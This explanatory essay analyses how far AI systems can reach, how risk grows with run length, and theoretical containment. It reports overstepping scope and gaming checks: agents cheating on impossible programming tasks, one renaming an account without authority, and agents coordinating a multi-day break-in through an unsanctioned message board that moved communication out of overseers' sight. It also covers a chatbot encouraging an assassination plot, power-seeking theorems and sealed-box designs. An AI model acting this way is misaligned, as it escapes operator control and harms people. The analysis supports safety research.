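Some people think a system that can only produce text could bring about very little, because its readers have to be convinced and then do the work with their own time, money and skill. In a pension investment experiment with 400 people, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that the gap between a participant's final choice and the AI's recommendation depended mostly on the initial gap, which suggests that most participants moved little. Research reviewed in *Tailored to you* (2026) also found that few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

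Others think text alone could bring about a great deal. The same review cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after twenty-minute conversations. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was wise and that he could do it. He took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence, where police arrested him, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Stix and colleagues warn that a persuaded reader might also grant the system extra access, giving it channels other than text.

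The Chail case shows that text can contribute to a serious act, but Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan. He was also one of the chatbot's many users. If one user in a million would respond to a chatbot this way, a system that talks to one random person has a one in a million chance of reaching such a person, while a system that talks to a million people has a 63% chance of reaching at least one. The case is therefore stronger evidence about widely used products than about a system with one reader.

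For a single reader, the evidence favours the sceptics about today's systems, at least when the reader can judge the advice and would have to give something up to follow it. It doesn't settle what a much more persuasive system could do, or what happens when the reader can't check the advice, as in the example of Alice. The formula suggests a precaution that works in either case. The system can reach only what *p* can reach, so a company can limit that reach by choosing a reader who has no authority to act alone. The same two pages reach much further if they go to a power grid operator than if they go to an archivist.

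### What distance and matter rule out

Messages travel much faster than objects. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it can get halfway round the Earth and back in a fifth of a second. That delay hardly matters for an email, but it is too long for a system to balance a robot that needs a correction every hundredth of a second, so the robot must have its own controller. Moving an object halfway round the Earth takes most of a day by air and weeks by sea. A system could avoid much of this delay by hiring somebody who is already there, which is one reason a marketplace for errands would matter if it worked as advertised.

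Materials and experiments are harder to speed up. Clear instructions can't replace a chemical the laboratory has run out of, and a new factory takes years to build. In a simulation based on archived measurements, Aspuru-Guzik's agent measured the best reaction conditions on about its seventh attempt, while a random order would have taken 14.5 attempts on average. If each measurement took a month, the agent would have saved more than seven months but still needed about seven.

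Physical conditions can also spoil an experiment. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that ran a physics experiment on diamond. The first results agreed with their theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents judged the result inconclusive, changed the procedure and ran the experiment again.

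None of this sets a fixed minimum time. A system with a better theory might need two measurements instead of seven, or might run all seven at once if it had enough instruments. Simulation can replace some experiments. Still, a plan that depends on making something new in the physical world will usually take time and involve suppliers, which gives people a chance to notice it.

These limits protect much less against the misuse of things that already exist. A dam already holds water and a power station already has fuel, so an AI system that a company has connected to their controls could cause harm without rare materials or new experiments.

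### Small dangerous regions and large harmless ones

The number of nodes a system connects to is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A system that can read every public web page but do nothing else has no reach in the sense used here, because information flows only from the pages to the system. A system that can set the dose on one hospital infusion pump reaches only the pump, the patient and perhaps a nurse, but it could kill the patient.

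Stein's data suggest that agents are moving from tools that read or analyse data to action tools, which change something directly, for example by sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, using downloads as a proxy for use. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions, where mistakes can be costly, were growing fast.

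A system with read-only access can still cause harm if it has some other outlet. For example, it can repeat confidential records in an answer. The material it reads can also let other people influence it, and Stein notes that an agent is more likely to meet malicious instructions when it reads the open web. Parisel describes the reverse case, an agent that can't read any sensitive data but can approve other people's access to it. A list of the files this agent can read would understate the risk.

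An effect is also worse if nobody can undo it. Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the original data and the recovery copies. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have separated them. If the company keeps a copy of its customer records on a disk the coding agent has no path to, it can restore them the next morning even if the agent deletes the originals.

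## How running time changes the risk

A graph of a system's reach shows what it could affect, but not how likely it is to do so during a particular run. That likelihood depends partly on how long the run lasts. The company's summariser runs for ten minutes at a time, while its group of agents runs for months, so the group has far more chances to act out of scope.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of an out-of-scope effect, and that attempts are independent. The formula is then the same as for unlisted channels, with attempts in place of channels:

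P(at least one effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| *n* = 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| *n* = 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| *n* = 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If an effect has a small probability *p* of happening on each independent attempt, the risk that it happens at least once in *n* attempts grows almost in proportion to *n* at first, and reaches about 63% when *n* equals 1/*p*. An effect that happens once in 10,000 attempts on average hardly matters to someone who makes ten, but a company that makes 10,000 attempts a day should expect to see it on most days.

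Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that models cheated on an average of 33% of one set of programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. When the models could submit up to ten answers and see which tests had failed, the rate rose to 38%. Ten independent attempts at 33% each would have given 98%. Apparently, a model that didn't cheat on a task at first usually didn't cheat on it later, so further attempts added little.

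*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the probability of breaking a rule at each opportunity, given that the run has been safe so far, is at least ε, then the risk after *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*, even if each step depends on earlier ones. Only moments when the system could break a rule count as opportunities, so an hour of reading documentation may add nothing to *n*.

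The risk does not always approach certainty as running time increases. If the hazard is one half at the first opportunity, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third and so on, it is always above zero, yet the system has about a 29% chance of staying safe forever. The common intuition that anything possible will happen eventually therefore holds only if the hazard doesn't fade too quickly.

### Runs that end in different ways

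Most runs end because the agent has finished, not because something has gone wrong. In Bouke's model a run can end in three ways, each with its own hazard:

- *s* is the probability at a given step that the system completes the task within its scope.
- *g* is the probability that it stops safely, for example by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person.
- *e* is the probability of an out-of-scope effect, which is the attempt rate times the boundary yield.

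Let *h* = *s* + *g* + *e*, the probability that the run ends at a given step in any of these ways. If the hazards are constant, the run reaches step *t* with probability (1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Adding up the chance of an out-of-scope effect at each of *K* steps gives

*F*(*K*) = *e* + *e*(1 − *h*) + … + *e*(1 − *h*)^(*K* − 1) = (*e*/*h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

As *K* grows, the risk approaches *e*/*h*, the share of endings that are out of scope. This limit is a poor guide to the risk of short runs. Bouke compares two systems that have ten attempts each, never stop safely, and are as likely to complete the task as to overstep. If *e* and *s* are both 1%, the risk is about 9%. If both are 10%, it is about 45%. With unlimited time, each system would overstep in half of its runs, but the one with the higher hazards approaches that rate in far fewer attempts.

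### Impossible tasks and the largest safe budget

An agent can't finish an impossible task, so *s* is zero and the most common harmless ending is gone. Suppose the company's coding agent has the same hazard as in the earlier example, *e* = 0.05% per step, and that on an ordinary task *s* is 0.8% and *g* is 0.15%. The table shows its risk on an ordinary task, on an impossible task, and on an impossible task when it never gives up.

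| Task | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Impossible, agent sometimes stops | 4.5% | 21.6% | 25% |
| Impossible, agent never stops | 4.9% | 39.4% | 100% |

The agent's chance of overstepping at any given step is the same in all three rows. After 100 steps the risks are still similar. By 1,000 steps nearly all the ordinary runs have ended, mostly harmlessly, while many of the impossible ones are still going.

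A safe stop also requires the environment to carry it out. In one incident that Bouke lists, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, then tried to give up seven more times. Its inclination to stop was high, but *g* was zero because a misconfiguration made the abort command fail.

If the company tolerates a risk of at most *r* per task, it can work out the longest run to allow. *F*(*K*) ≤ *r* means that (1 − *h*)^*K* ≥ 1 − *rh*/*e*. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *h*) is negative, gives

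*K* ≤ ln(1 − *rh*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*).

The budget is the largest whole number that satisfies this. If *r* is at least *e*/*h*, no limit is needed. With a tolerance of 2%, the agent may take 50 steps on an ordinary task and 41 on an impossible one where it sometimes stops. With a tolerance of 5%, the ordinary task needs no limit, but the impossible one needs a limit of 111 steps.

The company rarely knows beforehand which tasks are impossible. If it applies the 111-step limit to every task, the agent completes only 54% of its ordinary tasks instead of 80%. Making it easier for the agent to stop may reduce the completion rate by less.

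These budgets assume constant hazards, but an agent that knows its limit may behave differently near it. Bouke warns that hazards measured under one budget may therefore not hold under another. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke surveyed, 90 don't specify whether the agent knows its budget, and 79 don't distinguish running out of steps from failing. None has enough published data to estimate all three hazards, so the company would have to measure them itself.

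### Many copies

If *N* copies each run with the same budget, and their runs are independent, the probability that at least one oversteps is

1 − (1 − *F*(*K*))^*N*.

One copy of the coding agent has at most a 5% risk on an ordinary task. Twenty copies, each working on its own task, have a combined risk of up to 64%, because the other nineteen keep running when one finishes. A single agent that did the twenty tasks one after another would have the same total risk.

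Copies are not independent when they share a model, an environment or a difficult task. Bouke notes that the probability of at least one effect can then be anywhere from *F*(*K*) to *N* × *F*(*K*), or from 5% to 100% in this example. At 5%, either all twenty copies overstep together or none does. The company would have fewer bad days than with independent copies, but twenty effects on each bad day. The average number of effects is the same whether or not the copies are independent.

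Copies can also change one another's hazards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as a multi-day hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. When one agent posts what it has found, the others don't have to find it again. *N* communicating copies might therefore act like one agent with *N* times the budget, but Bouke regards this as a hypothesis to test, since sharing may also help the copies finish properly or persuade them to stop.

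### Whether the hazard stays constant

Most research on this question concerns the risk that an agent fails at its task, which is easier to measure than the risk that it causes effects outside the task's scope. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant probability of failing per minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

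Ord changed this view in 2026, after better-fitting curves suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish this. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. Twenty steps later, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones and the average has fallen to 2.2%, although no task has become safer. A company that sees few incidents late in its agents' runs could likewise wrongly conclude that the hazard falls as a run goes on.

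Zhao then tested directly whether a step becomes harder when it belongs to a longer task. The task was a chain of small sums in which each answer fed into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and again at 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. The biggest single cause seems to have been the longer list of numbers in the prompt, not the extra steps.

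These are small models doing arithmetic, and nothing in the experiment was out of scope. Still, the experiment shows that a hazard measured in short runs may be too low for long ones. A statistical model doesn't have to assume a constant hazard. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) studied when agents take a reward too early in a 20-step task, and estimated a separate baseline hazard for each step. This method requires records of what happened at each step, which most published evaluations lack.

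### Forgetting, drift and recovery

The hazard might rise partly because the agent loses track of its instructions. In the Tencent experiment, models broke rules that a summary had removed. Shen and colleagues found that a model can also neglect a rule that is still in its context. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks the agent to back up a file and then delete it. After a long, harmless conversation about subjects such as Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks it to resume the task and delete the file.

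After a long conversation, GPT-5.5 completed such tasks unsafely in 1% of runs when the user repeated the condition about the backup, and in 12.4% when the condition appeared only earlier in the conversation. After a short conversation, the rate was 1% whether or not the user repeated it. The long conversations had only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than a coding agent processes in a day, and nobody was trying to mislead the model. A fairly simple remedy, automatically repeating the relevant rules, made a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, much safer.

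Agents can drift from a task without forgetting any rule. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) retell a run in which an agent in a simulated software company, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of finding Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. The waiting added almost no danger, but one early step changed an account the agent had no authority to change.

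Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. The error that led to the failure appeared early, a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in about a third of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

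The sample contained only failures, so it mostly excluded runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and fixed it. Claude also labelled the records, and rated its own confidence as medium for more than half of them. The study is better evidence of how failures develop than of how often agents recover. If an error occurs early and nobody corrects it, a longer run gives the system more time to build on it.

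Feedback from failed attempts can also raise the risk as an agent runs longer. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks and often turned to out-of-bounds methods as they went on. An agent that has exhausted the permitted methods has mostly forbidden ones left, so it may try those more often even if its attitude to rules stays the same.

### How long agents can work

The best-known measure of how much agents can do on their own is the 50% time horizon of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR published the latest figures in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take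 a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The half-hour that Bengio and colleagues gave in February used a stricter standard, because it was for tasks that agents finish reliably.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

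The horizon measures task difficulty, not running time, so its effect on risk is uncertain. A better agent completes a given task in fewer steps, which raises *s* and lowers the risk for that task. But companies will give better agents longer tasks and leave them running for more steps, and some of those tasks will turn out to be impossible.

### Effort, impossible tasks and permission to stop

In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to join the message board when run at higher reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. Bouke estimates from OpenAI's chart that the rate was about zero at the three lowest of the seven settings and rose to about 7% at the highest.

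OpenAI also reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

By contrast, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found no forbidden tool use in 840 runs. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did routine jobs, such as processing invoices, at low or maximum reasoning effort. In each job, the agent's goal was to complete every item in a queue, but one item could be completed only with a forbidden tool. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated less when it could flag a task for a person, which ended the run. The cheating rate fell from 49% to 12% for o3 and changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

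| Study | Acceptable ending | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solving the task, which no model had done for 198 of 898 | Reasoning effort | Participation rose from about 0 to about 7% |
| OpenAI | The same | Whether any model had ever solved the task | 47 times as likely to be under discussion |
| Xu and Wu | Setting the impossible item aside | Reasoning effort | No forbidden tool use in 840 runs |
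| Zhong and colleagues | None in the main setup, then a flag that ended the run | The option to flag | GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% |

Extra effort may matter mainly when an agent has no acceptable way to finish, which would reconcile these results. In the office jobs, the rules required the agent to set the impossible item aside, and a run that did so counted as correct. The flag gave GPT-5 a similar option. OpenAI's agents had no such option on the tasks they couldn't solve, and they seldom gave up.

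"Maximum effort" in the office jobs was also very different from high effort for OpenAI's agents. It raised median reasoning from roughly 70 to 410 tokens for one version of the model and from roughly 100 to 460 for the other, but changed the median number of tool calls by at most one. The agents at maximum effort therefore had hardly any more opportunities to break a rule. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more reasoning than its products allow, so those agents searched for much longer.

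Bouke also suggests that the environment in the office study blocked the forbidden tool, so no violation could take effect. This doesn't match Xu and Wu's description of a tool that would have completed the item. The lack of violations in their study is better read as evidence that the agents seldom or never chose to use the tool. This evidence is weaker than the total of 840 runs suggests, because only 30 of them included a message, sent while the item was still open, that the forbidden tool counted towards the agent's target. No violations in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%.

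The 47-fold ratio compares rates per task, not per step, and a task that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. The ratio also does not show that impossible tasks make agents more willing to break rules. If *e* is the same for both kinds of task, making completion impossible multiplies the long-run risk by (*s* + *g* + *e*)/(*g* + *e*). For agents that rarely give up or overstep at any one step, *g* and *e* are small, so this factor could easily be 47. Longer runs alone might account for the ratio, although frustration, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, could also have raised *e*.

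A flag like the one in ImpossibleBench would help the company whether it made a model less inclined to cheat or only ended runs sooner. But the result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that some models don't use the flag even when they have it.

### What time limits and resets achieve

A time limit lowers *K*, and so lowers the risk of the run it ends, but it doesn't necessarily lower the total risk of attempting the task. If the hazard is constant, ten runs of 100 steps on the same impossible task have the same total risk as one run of 1,000 steps, which is 39% in the example of the agent that never stops. The limit helps if someone looks at the unfinished task and decides not to restart it, but not if a scheduler restarts the agent automatically.

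Resets can help more if the hazard rises during a run. A fresh start with the rules at the top of the instructions should prevent much of the forgetting that Shen and colleagues observed, and a shorter input may prevent some of the errors in Zhao's experiment. A reset also deletes whatever the agent had learned about ways round its restrictions, if it kept this only in working memory. But a reset doesn't correct a bad plan that the agent would choose again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failures, but that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

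Resetting an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made, which is the harder problem. The account named "Alex Turner" keeps its name, and payments already made still stand. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to a point before a payment may make the payment twice. The next run starts in a different environment from the last one, so its hazard may also differ.

Notes matter especially because they turn separate runs into something closer to one long run. The message board at OpenAI began with notes that agents had left in shared storage, where agents in other runs found them. The company took the affected server offline on 5 July 2026. Three days later, agents that had been in training while the old board existed started a new one by another method. OpenAI thinks training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, which made the idea more likely to occur to them.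 That tendency would be stored in the model's parameters, so deleting the notes would not remove it.

To make each run a fresh start, the company would therefore have to reset everything the agent could write to, or at least everything that later runs can read. This is practical for the summariser and for a coding agent in a disposable sandbox, but much less so for the group of agents, whose job is to build on its own earlier work for months. If the company stops that group, a computer that one of the agents has already rented will keep running until somebody finds it and shuts it down.

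## Limits of time and space in theory

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers outcomes when making choices, which is separate from how long it runs. A summariser that runs for ten minutes could word a summary to influence a decision next year, while an agent that runs for months might choose every step for its immediate result. Limiting the running time doesn't shorten the planning horizon, which is part of the system's goals. If a rented computer keeps running after a company has stopped its agents, this may be an oversight, or it may serve a goal that the agents had for the following months.

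Theorists have studied limits of both kinds, and limits on space, mostly for idealised machines.

### Predicting whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that nobody can write a program that always decides correctly whether an AI system is safe to run. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof shows that a perfect safety checker would be able to do this:

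1. Suppose that someone has written a checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is an isolated calculation. The new program is therefore harmful if *T* stops on *I*, and harmless if *T* runs forever.
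4. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker reports harm, *T* stops. If it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker exists.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one operation available to it harms people.

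The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University, points out that the theorem is about a method that works for *every* program. Engineers only need to understand the particular program they have written. For instance, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is clearly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

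This last suggestion suits the summariser better than the coding agent, whose job includes writing and running programs. For the coding agent, a better answer is that a checker can be designed to make only safe mistakes. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the proof, explains in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that while a checker is still running, nobody knows whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain the AI. But the company could set a deadline and refuse to run anything the checker has not proved harmless by then. It would reject some harmless programs but never have to accept a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that practical checkers will make some errors, but the theorem doesn't require any of those errors to be dangerous.

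The theorem also does not show that a capable system can get out of a restricted environment. Step 3 works only because an isolated calculation harms nobody, and step 2 needs a harmful action that the program can carry out. If the environment offers no such action, every program is harmless there, and the checker can report this without reading any of them. The theorem limits what people can learn by inspecting a program, but it does not settle whether the environment can limit harm.

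### The same question with a time limit

If a program's memory or running time is limited, another program can always determine whether it will do anything harmful. Suppose that a program has *m* bits of memory, receives all its input at the start and makes no random choices. It can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it is still running after 2^*m* steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will go through the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore run the program for 2^*m* steps and see whether it does anything harmful. But this check quickly becomes impractical as memory grows, because a program with only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

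A time limit is much more useful. If the company stops every run after *K* steps, the checker only has to simulate *K* steps. On the same kind of computer, this takes about ten minutes for the ten-minute summariser and six months for agents that will work for six months. In the worst case, no general method is much quicker than simulating the whole run, though a faster computer would help, and people can sometimes prove what a particular program will do without running it.

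Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to illustrate how the difficulty grows. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols among very simple machines that have *n* internal states, start with a blank tape and eventually stop. No single method finds the busy beaver for every *n*, though each *n* has an answer. The five-state case was still open in 2021. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled it in 2024, but the difficulty increases without limit as *n* grows.

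The checker also needs an accurate model of the world, because most AI systems receive information while they run. If the coding agent asks ten yes-or-no questions and nobody knows the answers beforehand, there are 1,024 possible runs to simulate. With a hundred questions there are about 10^30. The summariser is much easier to check, since its whole input is a folder that the company already has. One simulation, with any random choices fixed in advance, shows exactly which two pages it will write. But to predict what the employee will do after reading them, the checker would also need a model of the employee and of everybody the employee might influence.

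### An agent in a sealed room

Restrictions can also work by changing what an agent has reason to do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Such an agent might try to gain power in the world to control its own reward, so the design is meant to make that power useless to it.

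BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the computer displays some text, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens. The agent chooses its actions solely to increase its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward for that episode, so gaining power outside can't help it.

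BoMAI can run for any number of episodes and remembers what it learned in earlier ones, but its planning horizon is always a single episode. The safety argument relies on this horizon and the sealed door, so it does not require a short running time or a reset that deletes an agent's notes.

A difficulty is that BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It might believe that its reward is the number its operator enters, or whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both beliefs fit everything it has observed. But an agent with the second belief might have a reason to get people outside to change the stored number.

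Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* units of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A smaller *β* penalises memory more heavily. They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Their theorem states that

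P(from some episode onwards, the model BoMAI uses is always benign) → 1 as *β* → 0.

They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The results rest on several assumptions:

- **The truth is among the candidates.** BoMAI must start with some belief in the correct model of the world and of its mentor. To ensure this, its designers would have to include an enormous number of models, many of which simulate the whole world. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "not remotely tractable".
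- **Harmful beliefs take more memory.** Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must need more memory during an episode than the true one. This is plausible, because such a model has to keep track of events outside the room as well as inside. The evidence is thin, however. In ten simple test environments, such as balancing a pole, agents for larger environments tended to use larger neural networks.
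- **Nobody tampers with the computer.** This includes both the program and the stored rewards.
- **The room is sealed.** Nothing the agent does may affect the outside world, and through it the rewards, before the episode ends.

Cohen and colleagues take the last assumption seriously. They propose a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and they consider even unlikely channels such as gravitational waves. If the pressure in the vacuum rises, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. They think a large company could afford to build the installation.

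If the room leaks, the argument fails once the agent's actions can affect the outside world and those effects can return to change its reward within the same episode. A channel that only leads out gives the agent no new reason to use it, because the effects can't return to change its reward, although it could still carry accidental effects. Shorter episodes leave less time for effects to return, which would help more against plans that depend on building or shipping something than against an exchange of messages.

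Early mistakes are a more basic problem, because the theorem only covers what happens eventually and doesn't give a number of episodes after which the agent is safe. Before that point, BoMAI might use a model in which outside power is valuable, and one bad episode could be enough to cause serious harm. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn very soon that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the argument is informal. A smaller *β* strengthens the guarantee, but it also reduces the true model's initial weight if that model needs more memory than its rivals, which could slow BoMAI's learning.

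Even a permanently unambitious agent could cause harm through its operator. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and correct answers earn more reward only if the operator can recognise them. The operator could leave the room remembering a bad medical recommendation that hurts patients a year later. BoMAI would have no incentive to cause this harm or to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with damage outside the room to get a higher reward. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing, since the agent can act outside only through the operator.

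### Goals that are limited in scope

BoMAI's goal is limited in time, while the room limits its reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that the goal itself also be limited in space and effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips. Drexler's bounded services would mostly qualify as tasks.

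It is easy to write a goal that looks like a task but isn't. Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's goal has a value of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal is limited in space and time, and a few buckets of water seem to achieve the highest possible value. But the broomstick can't be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty. If it maximises expected value, it will keep adding water to make success slightly more likely. For example, if the chance of failure is 1% and each extra bucket halves it, the next three buckets raise the chance of success to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. Every further bucket also adds a little, so the broomstick floods the workshop.

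The broomstick could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It could then fill the cauldron and stop, with no reason to do more. But a plan that floods the workshop also passes the 95% test, so this rule permits excessive effort without rewarding it. Similarly, the deadline shortens the broomstick's planning horizon without ruling out effects after 1pm. A system with a short horizon has no reason to prepare for next year, but something it leaves behind may still do damage then.

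A target can also be too high to reach within the intended area. Suppose the company asks its coding agent to keep a website running until midnight on Friday. There is a 0.3% chance that a software fault takes the site down, a 0.5% chance that the hosting provider fails, and a 0.4% chance that an engineer switches the site off by mistake. If these risks are independent and the agent does nothing, the site stays up with probability 0.997 × 0.995 × 0.996, or 98.8%. The agent can raise this to 99.1% by repairing the software.

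| Required chance of success | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| 98% | Nothing |
| 99% | Repair the software |
| 99.9% | Repair the software and gain influence over both the provider and the engineer |

All three goals have the same deadline and concern the same website. But the plan that is safest for the website and reaches 99.9% would give the agent power over people who might need to shut it down. The company could avoid this by giving the limits priority over the target, so that the agent reports failure if it can't reach 99.9% by working on the software alone. The company would then have to define "working on the software alone" precisely enough to exclude unwanted influence on the engineer, which is much the same problem as listing the channels out of an environment.

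Other tasks need wide influence from the start. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink without going on to fill the future with pink cars. The job has an end, but cars are all over the world, and most owners would object. Limiting the goal to existing cars doesn't limit the power the AI would need to paint them.

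Finally, the limits would also have to apply inside the AI. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes a system that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. For example, if one part of the broomstick tried to improve its memory "as far as possible", it could undo a limit on the main goal. Yudkowsky warns that more resources and intelligence are useful for so many purposes that there would be many different places where designers had to remove the incentive to acquire them.

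### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved several theorems about this incentive. A small example shows how they work. Suppose that a system can take one of two first steps:

- start → dead end, where the world stays for good
- start → junction → any one of *n* destinations, where the world then stays for good

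The system's goal gives each place a value, drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The system adds up the values of the places the world is in over the next *T* steps, where *T* is its planning horizon. If it chooses the dead end, it gets that place's value *T* times. If it chooses the junction, it gets the junction's value once and then the value of the best destination *T* − 1 times.

The junction's value averages ½, and the best of *n* random values averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The dead end's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is below the average value per step on the other route is

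P(junction is better) = (1/*T*) × ½ + (1 − 1/*T*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Destinations | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 10 | Very long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *n* = 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| *n* = 9 | 50% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| *n* = 99 | 50% | 74.5% | 94.1% | 99% |

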